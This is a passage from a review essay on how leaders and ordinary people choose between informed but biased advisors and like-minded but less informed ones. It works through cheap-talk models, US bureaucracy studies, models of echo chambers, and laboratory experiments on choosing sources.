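If the larger gap is between 0.117 and 0.125, the leader can listen to the expert alone. He is then honest whatever his gap, and her loss is 0.042. Or she can listen to both advisors and accept that an expert with the larger gap will report a success regardless. Listening to both is better once q exceeds about 0.88. A leader who gradually finds that an inherited expert's preferences are closer to hers than she feared may therefore have reason to add a loyal aide.

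If the larger gap is above 0.125, she should consult both advisors at any q between 0 and 1. With even odds, her loss is 0.047, compared with 0.051 if she asks only the aide. She can fully believe the expert when he reports a failure, because an expert with the larger gap never reports one, but she discounts his reports of success. She keeps him because she is unsure of his gap, and would dismiss him if she knew it was the larger one.

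The receiver's loss is almost exactly the same, at 0.051, whether she consults only the aide with 80 per cent accuracy or only an expert who has an even chance of sharing her preferences.

The authors use the example of South Korea under Moon Jae-in, who appointed a long-serving technocrat as finance minister in 2018. Several months later, once the minister had shown he was willing to follow the government's direction, Moon added a progressive professor as policy chief. The authors cite the country's mild recession in 2020 as a sign that the pairing worked, but so many things affect an economy during a pandemic that this is weak evidence about the effect of two appointments.

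### Several advisors of doubtful loyalty

Uncertainty about advisors' preferences can also make consulting two experts worse than consulting one. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, Karakoç (2022) studies a decision maker with two partially informed experts, each of whom privately knows whether his own bias is moderate or extreme. If she is worried enough about extreme bias, she may do best to consult only one expert.

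The yes-or-no trials illustrate how moderate experts become harder to rely on when the leader consults more than one expert. Suppose the leader has no evidence of her own, each of two experts has seen one trial, and each is equally likely to be moderate or extreme. Extreme experts always report a success. A moderate expert reports honestly at gaps up to 0.111 if she asks only him, but only up to 0.105 if she asks both experts. A moderate expert with a gap of 0.108 is therefore honest only when he is the sole expert consulted.

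The problem also arises in large groups where some members know much more than others. Lahr and Winkelmann (2019), in *Fake Experts*, consider a receiver who must choose between two actions and hears from many senders. Most share her preferences. The rest are partisans, who want one particular action whatever the truth is, and she can't tell which senders they are.

If there were no partisans, she would give each sender a weight that depends on how sure he is. Let p₀ be the probability she starts with and p the sender's probability after seeing his evidence. The weight is

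ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

She adds up the weights and acts if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a regulator asks a panel of scientists whether a drug works, and initially thinks either answer equally likely. One scientist in ten is 99 per cent sure of the answer, and the others are 70 per cent sure. If none of the scientists is partisan, one who is 99 per cent sure outweighs five who are 70 per cent sure of the opposite.

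Partisans undermine this by claiming to be certain. If 2 per cent of the panel are partisans, half on each side, the regulator should treat a claim of 99 per cent certainty as 91 per cent, which outweighs two moderately confident opponents but not three. Once partisans make up more than about 13 per cent of the panel, a claim of near-certainty counts for no more than a claim of moderate confidence. She can then do no better than count the votes on each side and act if enough are in favour.

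If the regulator knew who the partisans were, she would lose only the information they hold. Because she doesn't, she also has to discount the people who know most, since partisans imitate them. Lahr and Winkelmann show that this can reverse the ranking of two panels. One is the panel above, and the other is equally large but has members who are all 75 per cent sure. If both panels are large and free of partisans, the regulator does better with the first, because it has a few real specialists, but she does better with the second if 20 per cent of each panel are partisans.

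So the regulator may prefer generalists to specialists even when most of the specialists share her aims, because she cannot tell which ones do. Migrow's leader, by contrast, knows exactly how far each advisor's preferences are from her own and still loses information.

### Rulers who fear betrayal

Leaders may also choose loyal but less competent people for reasons unrelated to information. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin model a dictator whose closest subordinate might betray him. In Migrow and colleagues' summary, a competent subordinate makes the regime more stable but can also make rebellion more likely. Rulers of fragile regimes therefore settle for loyal people of lower ability. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls this the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

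Later work develops the same idea. In Zakharov's (2016) *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be in each period, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. The paper uses subordinates' outside options to explain why a dictator might want an incompetent subordinate. Gehlbach is working with two co-authors on a model in which the subordinate can try to take the ruler's place in a coup.

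A dictator in these models gives up good service to survive. The leader advised by an expert and an aide faces no such threat, and she picks the aide only when he leaves her better informed. An outside observer might see a mediocre loyalist in a high post in both cases. But if the dictator no longer risked being overthrown, he would not need to avoid competent people for fear of betrayal. A leader who chose loyalists for their advice would have no reason to change, because her experts' preferences would be as far from hers as before.

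### What appointments in the US government show

The best field evidence on the effects of political disagreement concerns people who carry out policy. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched the personnel records of US federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. They then studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy services and construction work for the government and monitor the contracts.

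Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party with the same officer's contracts under other presidents. Officers whose party gains the White House serve as a comparison for those whose party loses it. Comparing Democratic officers with Republican officers could mislead, because the two groups may differ in ability or handle different kinds of purchases.

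Across 1,079,923 contracts, costs exceeded the initial value by 18.6 per cent on average. Political misalignment added about 1 percentage point, or 6 per cent of the average overrun. The effect was 1.8 points for contracts of at least $25,000 and too small to distinguish from zero for cheaper ones. Among contracts expected to last about five months or more, misalignment also lengthened delays by about 4 per cent of the average. The cost results were similar after the changes from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump, so they don't seem to reflect one unusual president.

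Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that misaligned officers received more work or harder contracts, or that good performance helped their careers less. They think the most likely explanation is morale. In 5.6 million responses to a survey of federal staff, people who were more likely to be Democrats said they were more willing to exert effort when a Democrat was president. This part of the evidence is weaker because the survey was anonymous and didn't ask about party, so the researchers had to estimate each person's politics from their sex, minority status and department.

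The procurement results therefore show that disagreement does harm, but through how people do their jobs rather than through the advice they give. No officer in the study was advising the president, and letting a contract run over budget is different from distorting a report to change a policy. The study's closest evidence on communication is that politically aligned staff reported more trust in their supervisors and more frequent and constructive feedback. Those effects were considerably smaller than the ones on morale, and the feedback went from supervisor to employee, whereas advice goes from employee to supervisor.

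The results are also consistent with Che and Kartik's argument that an adviser with a different opinion works harder because he hopes to change the decision maker's mind. A procurement officer who dislikes the president's agenda has no comparable opportunity to change the president's mind, so disagreement is more likely to discourage him.

Research on political appointees examines the other side of the trade-off, what a government loses by giving up experience. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) used the scores that the George W. Bush administration gave to more than 600 federal programmes. Agencies and the White House budget office answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme and turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Results counted for half of the score, and purpose, planning and management for the rest.

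Programmes run by politically appointed bureau chiefs scored systematically lower than those run by career civil servants. The career managers had more experience in their bureaus and had stayed longer in their posts, both of which were associated with higher scores. The appointees were better educated and had more varied careers and more management experience outside government, but none of this was associated with performance. *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010), a later study of 1,016 programmes, found that appointees from the president's campaign or party did worse than other managers, including other appointees.

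These comparisons are less secure than the one for procurement officers, because they involve different managers running different programmes. A president might, for example, send appointees to programmes that were already in trouble. Lewis answers that errors in the scores matter only if they are related to who runs a programme, and that statistical controls can deal with known sources of bias. Such controls work only for sources that someone has thought of and measured.

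Even if the managers account for the whole difference in scores, the scores measure only how well they run programmes. A long-serving bureau chief may get better results than a campaign veteran and still tell the president less about what isn't working. Lewis acknowledges that an administration's idea of good performance has to include responsiveness to its agenda, which the scores also leave out.

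There is better evidence that presidents choose people who share their politics. Spenkuch and colleagues found that the share of Democrats among political appointees was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Among career civil servants, whom presidents can't easily replace, party shares hardly changed when the other party won the presidency.

The loss of competence seems greatest near the top of government. Krause and O'Connell (2019) studied the trade-off between loyalty and competence in appointments of top federal officials, and Migrow and colleagues cite them for the conclusion that loyalty tends to displace expertise in specific policies at that level. They also cite Parsneau (2013), who found that presidents put loyalty ahead of experience when nominating officials just below cabinet rank in their highest-priority departments.

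We would expect this if presidents thought that experts with different preferences would mislead them. But these officials also run departments, so a president who worried only about effort or obedience would make similar choices, as would one who wanted to reward supporters. To isolate the value of a like-minded advisor's information, a researcher would need to know what each advisor knew, what he told the leader and what she then decided, none of which is in personnel records or programme scores.

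## Judging reliability by agreement, and the growth of echo chambers

So far the receiver has usually known how good a source's evidence is, even when she was unsure of his preferences or outlook. If she doesn't know this either, she can judge it by comparing what he tells her with what she already believes. This is reasonable, but it leads people with different beliefs to trust different sources. It is also one of several ways in which people can form an *echo chamber*, a group whose members hear mainly one another and discount outsiders.

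### Why agreement raises trust

Suppose the investor is 80 per cent sure that a boom is coming and not a slump. A columnist she has never read before is equally likely to be a good forecaster, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a guesser, who tosses a coin. By her own beliefs, a good forecaster predicts a boom with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a guesser does so with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that he is a good forecaster:

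- if he predicts a boom, 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50) = **60%**
- if he predicts a slump, 0.26/(0.26 + 0.50) = **34%**

She trusts a forecaster more when he agrees with her, but not out of vanity. She expects a boom, so she expects people who know about the economy to predict one. If she had no opinion, she could learn nothing about his ability from his forecast. If she were 95 per cent sure of a boom, a forecast of a slump would cut her estimate of the chance that he is any good to 22 per cent.

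A reader who is 80 per cent sure of a slump draws the opposite conclusions from the same column. Suppose the columnist predicts a slump and then makes a forecast on another question, about which neither reader has an opinion. The investor will be 64 per cent confident in that second forecast and the other reader 74 per cent, so their disagreement about the economy makes them disagree about the second question too. Suen bases a theory of group formation on this kind of inference. In the theory, people take those who share their beliefs to be better informed, so they sort themselves into like-minded groups, each of which thinks itself superior.

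### Using the same belief twice

The investor can revise her views of the columnist and the economy in a single calculation. If he predicts a boom, her confidence in a boom rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If he predicts a slump, it falls to 63 per cent. These figures already allow for her doubts about him. She would be wrong to lower her opinion of him first, because he predicted a slump, and then use that lower opinion to weigh the same forecast. That would count her initial belief twice and leave her 70 per cent sure of a boom instead of 63.

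The error is modest with one columnist but grows quickly with the number of sources. Suppose she reads ten such columnists, each equally likely to be good, and five predict a boom and five a slump. She has good reason to trust the first five more, since each has a 55 per cent chance of being a good forecaster, against 26 per cent for each of the others. Even so, the forecasts cancel out, and she should still be 80 per cent sure of a boom. If she counts only the five who agree with her, she ends up 99.6 per cent sure.

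Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes an everyday version of this mistake. A man who believes in the Paleo diet gathers a circle of people whom he trusts because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for very little, even if each of them reached the belief independently, because he chose them for it. Nguyen adds that people easily forget to discount such agreement, since some time usually passes between choosing their friends and hearing them agree.

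Agreement is also worthless as a test if the investor got her belief from the source. If last month's column made her 80 per cent sure, this month's column will seem sensible.

Even a correct calculation can mislead her when her initial belief is wrong. If a slump is in fact coming, a good forecaster will probably predict it, and her estimate of the chance that he is good will fall from 50 to 37 per cent on average. For a guesser, it will fall only to 47 per cent. So when she most needs a good source, she tends to trust him less than a bad one. She can correct this only if she sees the outcome, which is impossible on questions that are never settled. Once the slump arrives, her estimate of the chance that a columnist who predicted it is good rises to 64 per cent.

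*Optimal Echo Chambers* (2020) extends this argument with a model in which a decision maker draws a signal from unbiased sources of varying quality and can do better by sampling only signals close to what she already expects. Suppose the investor's own estimate of next year's growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Half of all forecasters have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the other half 5 points, and she can't tell which are which. A forecast 1 point above her estimate has a 76 per cent chance of coming from an accurate forecaster, and it raises her estimate by 0.6 points. A forecast 4 points above has only a 1 per cent chance, and it raises her estimate by 0.2 points. Forcing her to listen to the outliers may therefore make her less accurate and lead her to give less weight to anything she hears.

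### What sources do about it

Sources know that readers judge them in this way. In Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), *Media Bias and Reputation*, news firms slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs to build a reputation for quality. For example, the investor, still 80 per cent sure of a boom, reads a newspaper that is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. An excellent paper's reporters are always right about what is coming, and the paper prints what they find. An ordinary paper's reporters are right 90 per cent of the time.

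If both kinds are honest, an excellent paper predicts a boom 80 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 74 per cent. Predicting a slump therefore damages a paper's reputation slightly, so an ordinary paper whose reporters expect a slump is tempted to print "boom". The temptation disappears only when the ordinary paper also predicts a boom 80 per cent of the time, which it does by suppressing 23 per cent of its reporters' warnings. The investor allows for this, so whatever the paper prints, she still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is excellent. The slant gains the paper nothing on average, and it lowers her chance of guessing correctly from 95 to about 94 per cent. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise find that bias can arise even when it makes everyone in the market worse off.

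Readers still don't want slanted news, but here they can't tell which kind of paper they are reading. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias when readers get independent evidence about what happened. In the example, the ordinary paper becomes fully honest once the investor finds out the truth at least three times in ten, because a paper that suppresses a warning would then be shown to be wrong too often. Gentzkow and Shapiro also find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias.

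### Telling an expert from a quack

A receiver who hears two sources can also keep them honest by comparing them. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who hears two speakers and must choose one. One speaker is an expert who knows the state, and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it. Both know which of them is the expert, and each wants only to be chosen. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The judge has her own estimate of it, which is off by at most ε, with all errors in that range equally likely. She can therefore rule out any claim more than ε away from her estimate, but she can't rank the remaining claims.

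If the expert tells the truth, his claim always passes this test. When the quack's claim fails, the receiver knows who the expert is and what the state is. When both claims pass, the two speakers are equally likely to be the expert. If she then chose between them by tossing a coin, the quack would always make a claim near the middle of the range, where her evidence is least likely to contradict him. With ε at 0.5, a claim in the middle passes half the time, and a claim at either end passes only a quarter of the time.

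In the best equilibrium for the judge, she makes up for this by favouring whichever surviving claim is further from the middle. Doing so doesn't make her less accurate, because the two speakers are equally likely to be right. The quack then gains nothing by sticking to the middle, so he spreads his claims evenly over the whole range, as the expert's true reports are, and the expert does best to tell the truth. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure, including a longer debate, would help her identify the expert more often.

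The table follows from their formulas. The range here is twice as wide as the one used for the investor's savings, so the same relative error gives a loss four times as large.

| Largest error in the judge's evidence (ε) | Chance that she learns the state exactly | Chance that she picks the expert | Her loss before hearing them | Her loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 0.167 | 0.067 |
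| 0.5 | 58% | 79% | 0.063 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 91% | 0.012 | 0.001 |

Listening to the same two speakers can widen the gap in knowledge between a well-informed and a poorly informed audience. Neither audience knew the exact state beforehand, but afterwards the well-informed audience knows it 81 per cent of the time and the poorly informed one 33 per cent. Hörner and Onuchic offer this as an explanation of unequal knowledge that doesn't rely on echo chambers. They also point out that whether inequality grows depends on the measure. The poorly informed audience's loss falls by 0.1 and the well-informed audience's by only 0.011, although the well-informed audience's loss falls by a larger proportion.

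The expert stays honest in all the extensions, but the quack doesn't always spread his claims evenly. If middling states are more common, for instance, he stops making the most extreme claims. The result also describes only the best equilibrium, and in another both speakers babble. Nor is it obvious that real audiences favour the less expected of two plausible stories. If they favoured the more familiar one when in doubt, the quack would have even more reason to pander.

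### When separate rooms carry more information

In a group, each person is both a source and a receiver. In *Why Echo Chambers are Useful*, Jann and Schottmüller (2018) let people choose which room to join, and whatever a person reports reaches everyone there. The best decision depends on the sum of many separate yes-or-no facts. Each person gets a signal about one of these facts, and the signal is right with probability p. Everyone then makes their own decision, but also cares somewhat about the decisions of others. In the simplest version, there are two groups whose preferences differ by b.

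A report that people believe moves every listener's decision by 2p − 1. Exaggerating to listeners who share the speaker's preferences only does harm, while exaggerating to the rest may move them closer to what he wants. Applying the overshooting test to the whole audience, he is honest if

**b × (share of his listeners who belong to the other group) ≤ p − 1/2**

In an example with two groups of five, each person's signal is right 80 per cent of the time. When all ten meet, five of each speaker's nine listeners belong to the other group, so everyone is honest as long as the gap between the groups' preferences is no more than 0.54. A speaker talking privately to one member of the other group would be honest only up to a gap of 0.3. A public meeting can sustain honesty at wider gaps because the speaker doesn't want to mislead his own side.

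With a gap of 0.6, nobody in the common room is credible, so each person has only their own signal. Separating the groups gives each person five signals. Everyone is then better informed, even by the other group's standards, and nobody is worse off. Jann and Schottmüller add that the need for separation grows when people are unsure of one another's preferences and when public information is available, since public information can make lying safer, as the investor's own evidence did.

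Separation isn't always an improvement, though, and people don't always choose it when it is. Three cases follow from the same formulas.

With a gap of 0.5, a single room would give everyone ten honest signals, but groups that have already separated may stay separate. A person who crosses over alone joins five people who can't believe him. Their five honest reports and his own signal give him six signals instead of five, but the four people he left behind each lose one. If he cares more than a quarter as much about each of their decisions as about his own, he stays where he is, and everyone has five signals instead of ten.

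With a gap of 0.6, separation is best, but if he cares less than that about the others, he crosses over to eavesdrop. Jann and Schottmüller mean this when they warn that people may segregate too little.

The third case has a group of seven and a group of three, again with a gap of 0.6. In a common room, the seven are honest because most of their listeners are on their own side. The three can't be believed, but each of them hears seven honest reports and so has eight signals, including their own. In a room of their own, each would have three. Members of the majority have seven signals either way, so an echo chamber would hurt only the minority.

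Jann and Schottmüller also report patterns in Twitter data that are consistent with their model. This is weak support, because similar patterns can arise even when nobody is trying to find people they can talk to honestly. Törnberg's *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* simulates people who leave a community only when almost everyone around them disagrees with them. Each departure leaves the remaining dissenters more isolated, so more of them leave, and mixed communities become highly uniform.

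### Learning from friends or influencing opponents

People also talk to change minds, and a like-minded listener is nearly useless for that. Meng (2021), in *Learning from like-minded people*, models this trade-off. People start with different beliefs about the state and choose their partners before seeing any evidence. Each then gets a private signal, sends the partner a message and acts.

Suppose an optimist is 80 per cent sure of a boom, a pessimist is 80 per cent sure of a slump, and each will see a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. One contrary signal isn't enough to change either person's mind, but two are. By the optimist's beliefs, honestly exchanging signals would raise another optimist's chance of being right from 80 to 83 per cent, and the pessimist's from 20 to 57 per cent. The optimist could therefore expect to do far more good by talking to the pessimist.

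But the optimist wouldn't be honest with the pessimist. His message can change the pessimist's choice only if the pessimist's own signal pointed to a boom. In that case, even if the optimist's signal pointed to a slump, the two signals would cancel out and leave the optimist with his original belief, so he would still want the pessimist to bet on a boom. He would therefore report a boom whatever he had seen, and the pessimist, knowing this, would ignore him, a problem that doesn't arise between two optimists.

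Meng finds that when signals and actions are both yes-or-no, people pair up with others like themselves, even though this is inefficient for society. This conclusion is less reassuring than Jann and Schottmüller's, partly because the two models differ in what people disagree about. In Meng's model, people disagree about the facts, and each thinks the other is making a mistake that evidence could correct.

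*Echo Chambers* (Giovanniello, 2021) models voters who discuss candidates. Each of two parties has either a moderate or an extreme candidate. Some voters learn the truth about a candidate from advertisements, and can then pass it on to their contacts, hold it back or lie about it. They know their contacts' politics, and they speak as if each listener's vote would decide the election. They are honest only with contacts who lean towards the same party and whose views are close enough to their own.

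Voters with similar politics can't always trust each other. Suppose the left party's candidate is at 0.2 if moderate and 0.1 if extreme, and the right party's is at 0.8 if moderate and 0.9 if extreme. If both are moderate, a voter at 0.49 votes left and one at 0.51 votes right. Each would then like to persuade the other that the candidate they themselves oppose is an extremist, so neither can believe such a claim. Voters at 0.46 and 0.49 would vote the same way in every case if they knew the candidates' positions. But a voter at 0.44 always votes left, so a voter at 0.49 can't rely on them to report that the left-wing candidate is extreme.

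People inside such a group gain news they can trust, while people with few like-minded contacts miss it. A party does best to advertise at random and let its message spread when voters have many like-minded contacts. When they have few, little news spreads, and the party targets its advertisements at people who would otherwise vote for its opponent.

### What a like-minded group loses

Jann and Schottmüller give each person a signal about a separate fact, which makes a group of friends as informative as it could be. Real friends tend to read the same things and make the same mistakes. If the errors of n equally good sources have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, ten friends are as informative as 1.8 independent sources, and adding more friends can never raise that number above two. An investor choosing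 between ten honest friends and one slanted expert should therefore count the friends as about two independent sources.

People who share preferences may also fail to share what they know. *Selected Communication* (Stratton, 2026) studies peers who would never lie to each other but must make a small effort to meet. In one example, two people each have to guess between two equally likely answers, and their private evidence leaves them at most 75 per cent sure. Someone who is 75 per cent sure has no reason to meet, because nothing the other person knows could change their guess. Someone who is 60 per cent sure would make the effort only to meet a person who is 75 per cent sure of the opposite. Since those people don't make the effort, nobody else has a reason to either. So no one talks, however small the effort, although both would be better off if they had agreed in advance to meet.

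People can become polarized without being careless with evidence. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2021) studies people who all receive first-hand news of the same amount and quality and share it with friends, some of them selectively. Listeners know that some friends are selective and update by Bayes' rule, but small misperceptions about how selective those friends are can be enough to make listeners' beliefs diverge.

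In the simplest case, a listener doesn't realise that her friends select which news they pass on. Suppose a slump is coming, and each piece of news is right 60 per cent of the time. Out of 100 pieces, she sees 40 that point to a boom and 60 that point to a slump. A friend sees 100 others and passes on all 40 that point to a boom but only 30 of the 60 that point to a slump. She now has 80 pieces for a boom and 90 for a slump, so she still leans the right way. With three such friends, she has 160 for a boom and 150 for a slump, so the extra news leads her to expect a boom. Someone whose friends filter in the other direction becomes more and more sure of a slump. If each piece of news were right 80 per cent of the time, this amount of filtering wouldn't mislead her however many friends she had.

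### Not hearing outsiders and not believing them

These accounts describe two different conditions, which Nguyen argues people often confuse. Members of an *epistemic bubble* don't hear outsiders. This may happen by accident, because they get their news from friends they chose for their company. Members of an echo chamber, in Nguyen's narrower sense of the term, have learned to distrust outsiders and to trust insiders far more. A person can leave a bubble simply by hearing the arguments they have missed, but the same arguments may have no effect on someone in an echo chamber, or may make matters worse.

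The distinction between bubbles and echo chambers affects what counts as evidence. Several studies have found that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites, and concluded that worries about echo chambers are exaggerated. Nguyen replies that such data count only against bubbles, because someone can read a newspaper every day without believing it.

A leader can protect his followers' distrust of outsiders by predicting that outsiders will deny what he teaches. When they do, their denials seem to confirm that he is right, but outsiders would deny a false teaching too. If they would certainly deny it when he is right, and would do so 95 per cent of the time when he is wrong, a follower who thought he had a 50 per cent chance of being right should raise that only to about 51 per cent. A follower who feels greatly reassured is therefore making a mistake.

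A conspiracy theory does more damage, because it leads a believer to treat many independent sources as one. If ten independent columnists of the kind described earlier all predict a slump, the investor should be practically certain of it. But if she believes that one person writes all ten columns, she is right, given that belief, to count them as one forecast and remain 63 per cent sure of a boom.

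Most of the models explain why people don't hear outsiders. Limited attention can be enough, as in *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (2021), and so can attachment to familiar experts or selective sharing by friends. Exposure would help in these cases, at least if it lasted long enough for people to learn how to interpret what they heard. Meng's pairs don't hear outsiders either, but partly because they expect people who think differently to send less truthful messages.

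In Jann and Schottmüller's model, distrust also keeps people in different rooms from talking to each other, and it is justified because people with different preferences would mislead one another. Opening the rooms to everyone could then destroy the honest communication inside each one. Giovanniello's voters hear everyone but believe only their own side, again with good reason. The investor who judges columnists by agreement comes closest to the process Nguyen fears, because each disagreement lowers her trust in the people who could correct her. But unlike a member of Nguyen's echo chamber, she still moves some way towards their view each time.

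Nguyen accepts that a pattern of trust very similar to an echo chamber's can be appropriate. An opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have been right to distrust most of the people around him. Carey and Ventham go further in *There is no fresh air*, arguing that echo chambers can be neutral or even good for their members, and that existing definitions are so broad that nobody can avoid belonging to many echo chambers. So when a receiver chooses a source, whether she distrusts outsiders matters less than whether she has grounds for distrust that don't come from the insiders.

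## What people do when they must choose a source

In a laboratory, researchers control whether a source gains by misleading the receiver, and so whether she has good grounds for distrust. If the source does gain, she has reason to prefer a like-minded one, even one that knows less. If it doesn't, and she only wants to be right, she should ask whoever knows most. In several experiments, people turn too readily to well-informed opponents who may mislead them, but also too readily to like-minded sources when nobody gains by misleading them.

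### Informants who want to win an election

Ahn, Huckfeldt and colleagues (2009), in *Expertise and Bias in Political Communication*, let 168 people choose informants who were free to lie. (The journal version is *Expertise and Bias in Political Communication Networks* (2013).) Each of the 12 sessions had two groups of seven, who voted in about 15 elections between two imaginary candidates. Every voter kept a fixed position on a scale from 1 to 7, and the candidates took new positions on that scale in each election. Voters started each round with 100 units of experimental money, worth a dollar. They gained 50 if the candidate nearer to them won and lost 50 if the other did.

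Voters knew only that one candidate's position was between 1 and 6 and the other's was between 2 and 7. They could buy readings of the candidates' positions, each accurate to within 3 points. Some voters could get up to four readings, either free or for 5 units each, while others could get up to two for 25 units each. Everyone then saw each voter's position and how many readings each had bought, and could ask two people for an estimate. Asking someone in their own group was free, and asking someone in the other group cost 10 units. The person asked could refuse or lie.

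Two voters want different winners only when the midpoint between the candidates falls between the voters' positions. If all pairs of candidate positions are equally likely, voters at 1 and 7 disagree in 31 of the 36 possible elections, while voters at 3 and 4 disagree in only 5. An informant therefore has more reason to mislead a voter whose position is further from the informant's own.

Informants distorted their reports more when the voter's position was further from their own. An informant who thought a candidate stood at 1 reported about 1.5 to a voter who shared the informant's position and about 2.9 to one at the opposite end of the scale. An informant who thought the candidate stood at 7 reported about 6.4 to the like-minded voter and 5.2 to the distant one. As the informant's belief moved from 1 to 7, reports therefore rose by about 4.9 points to like-minded voters but only 2.3 to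 the most distant voters.

The table shows how often a voter with cheap access to readings asked a given member of the same group. The last column combines two of the regressions to give the average change in an informant's report when a candidate's true position changes by one point.

| Informant's position | Readings bought | Chance that the voter asks this informant | Movement in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
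| Same as the voter's | 0 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Same as the voter's | 2 | 28% | 0.5 |
| Same as the voter's | 4 | 57% | 0.7 |
| Opposite end | 2 | 12% | 0.2 |
| Opposite end | 4 | 33% | 0.3 |

Voters preferred informants who stood close to them, but they cared much more about expertise. One extra reading raised an informant's chance of being asked as much as standing 3.6 points closer, so voters asked a fully informed opponent slightly more often than a like-minded informant with two readings, even though the like-minded informant's reports followed the truth more closely. The last column is only a rough measure of how useful a report was, because it leaves out random variation. The mistake also did voters little harm, since one vote among 14 rarely decides an election.

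The price of asking outsiders had a large effect. On average, people received 1.68 requests per round from their own group and 0.26 from the other group, whose members had to pay ten cents to ask them. Some voters had also used up their budgets on readings. So people who talk mainly to their own group may do so because its members are easier to reach, rather than because they prefer them.

Ahn and colleagues then simulated four groups of nine people who chose informants at the rates seen in the laboratory. When both information and preferences differed between groups, about three-quarters of the information in circulation came from the best-informed group, whose preferences were furthest from those of the least-informed group. With the candidates at opposite ends of the scale, reports from the best-informed group to the least-informed one differed from the informant's own belief by 1.7 points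 on average, compared with 0.3 for reports within the least-informed group. Members of the least-informed group could therefore ask either like-minded people who knew little or well-informed opponents who reported their beliefs less faithfully.

### Why advice harmed the better-informed

In *The overvaluing of expertise in discussion partner choice*, Ahn and Ryan (2015) ran another group experiment in which people chose whom to talk to. Discussion didn't improve the groups' decisions overall. It helped the less-informed participants and harmed the better-informed ones. They attribute this partly to people being too willing to seek out more expert partners whose initial preferences differed from their own.

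We would see the same pattern if people believed too much of what they heard. Suppose the salesperson with a gap of 0.2 tells the investor x + 0.2, and she believes him and ignores everything else she knows. Her loss is then 0.04. Without him, it would have been 0.083 if she had no information of her own and 0.028 if she had looked at four industries herself, so his advice helps her in the first case and hurts her in the second.

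A receiver who used advice as well as possible would not, on average, make worse decisions after hearing it, because she could always ignore it. The harm to better-informed participants is therefore evidence of a mistake, either in choosing the partner or in using what the partner said. Receivers in the experiment by Farina and colleagues made a similar mistake when they corrected too little for selected evidence.

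### Slanted sources that follow a known rule

Montanari and Nunnari tested the earlier argument about optimists and pessimists using experts who were slanted but didn't respond to the receiver. Their 201 participants had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of ten. They could first consult one of two experts. Both told the truth when informed, but when uninformed, one always said "blue" and the other always said "red". Each person played five rounds and earned a dollar for a correct guess in one round chosen at random.

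| Blue balls in the urn | Error rates (blue-leaning, red-leaning) | Best chance of guessing correctly with each | Share who consulted the blue-leaning expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50%, 50% | 80%, 70% | 66% |
| 8 | 50%, 50% | 90%, 80% | 70% |
| 6 | 70%, 30% | 72%, 82% | 24% |
| 8 | 70%, 30% | 86%, 80% | 24% |

When the experts were equally reliable, most people sensibly chose the one who leaned towards the more likely colour. When the red-leaning expert was more reliable, about three-quarters chose him whether the urn held six blue balls or eight, although with eight this was a mistake. Montanari and Nunnari conclude that people followed a simple rule of asking the more reliable source, and gave too little weight to the starting odds, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*.

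People may also have wanted certainty. With eight blue balls, the red-leaning expert gives a conclusive answer 56 per cent of the time and the blue-leaning one only 6 per cent. But the red-leaning expert's conclusive answers are all "blue", which the participant would have guessed anyway. Montanari and Nunnari doubt that a desire for certainty explains everything, because people often disregarded conclusive answers. When the blue-leaning expert said "red", which proved that the ball was red, participants followed it only 83 per cent of the time.

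In the last case in the table, participants guessed correctly 3.4 percentage points less often than if they had ignored the experts and always said "blue". That difference is smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't show that consulting the experts made them worse off. If they had chosen the better expert and reasoned correctly, they would have gained 7.7 points.

### Like-minded strangers and meaningless shapes

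In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) removed both the conflict of interest and the slant. American participants judged whether coloured shapes belonged to a made-up category, "blaps", and whether they agreed with various political statements. After each answer they saw the supposed answer of one of four other people, who were in fact computer programs. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80 per cent of the political statements and two on 20 per cent. In each pair, one program classified 80 per cent of the shapes correctly and the other 50 per cent.

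No rule distinguished blaps from other shapes, so participants could do no better than chance on their own and had much to gain from an accurate source. They expected a performance bonus of $2.50 to $7.50, though everyone who finished received $5. Of the 154 people in the learning stage, the 97 who could reliably tell which sources shared their politics went on to the main task. They classified another 120 shapes, choosing which of two sources to consult for each one.

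| Source | Share of choices | Rated competence at the task (0–100) | Share of choices in the replication | Rated competence in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% accurate | 33% | 75 | 33% | 72 |
| Similar politics, 50% accurate | 30% | 69 | 27% | 67 |
| Different politics, 80% accurate | 24% | 63 | 23% | 62 |
| Different politics, 50% accurate | 13% | 56 | 18% | 58 |

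In the original experiment, participants consulted the like-minded source that was guessing more often than the accurate source with different politics. This result is less certain after a replication with 101 people, where the gap between 27 and 23 per cent was not statistically significant. But participants in the replication again chose like-minded sources more often overall and rated the like-minded guesser as more competent than the accurate source with different politics.

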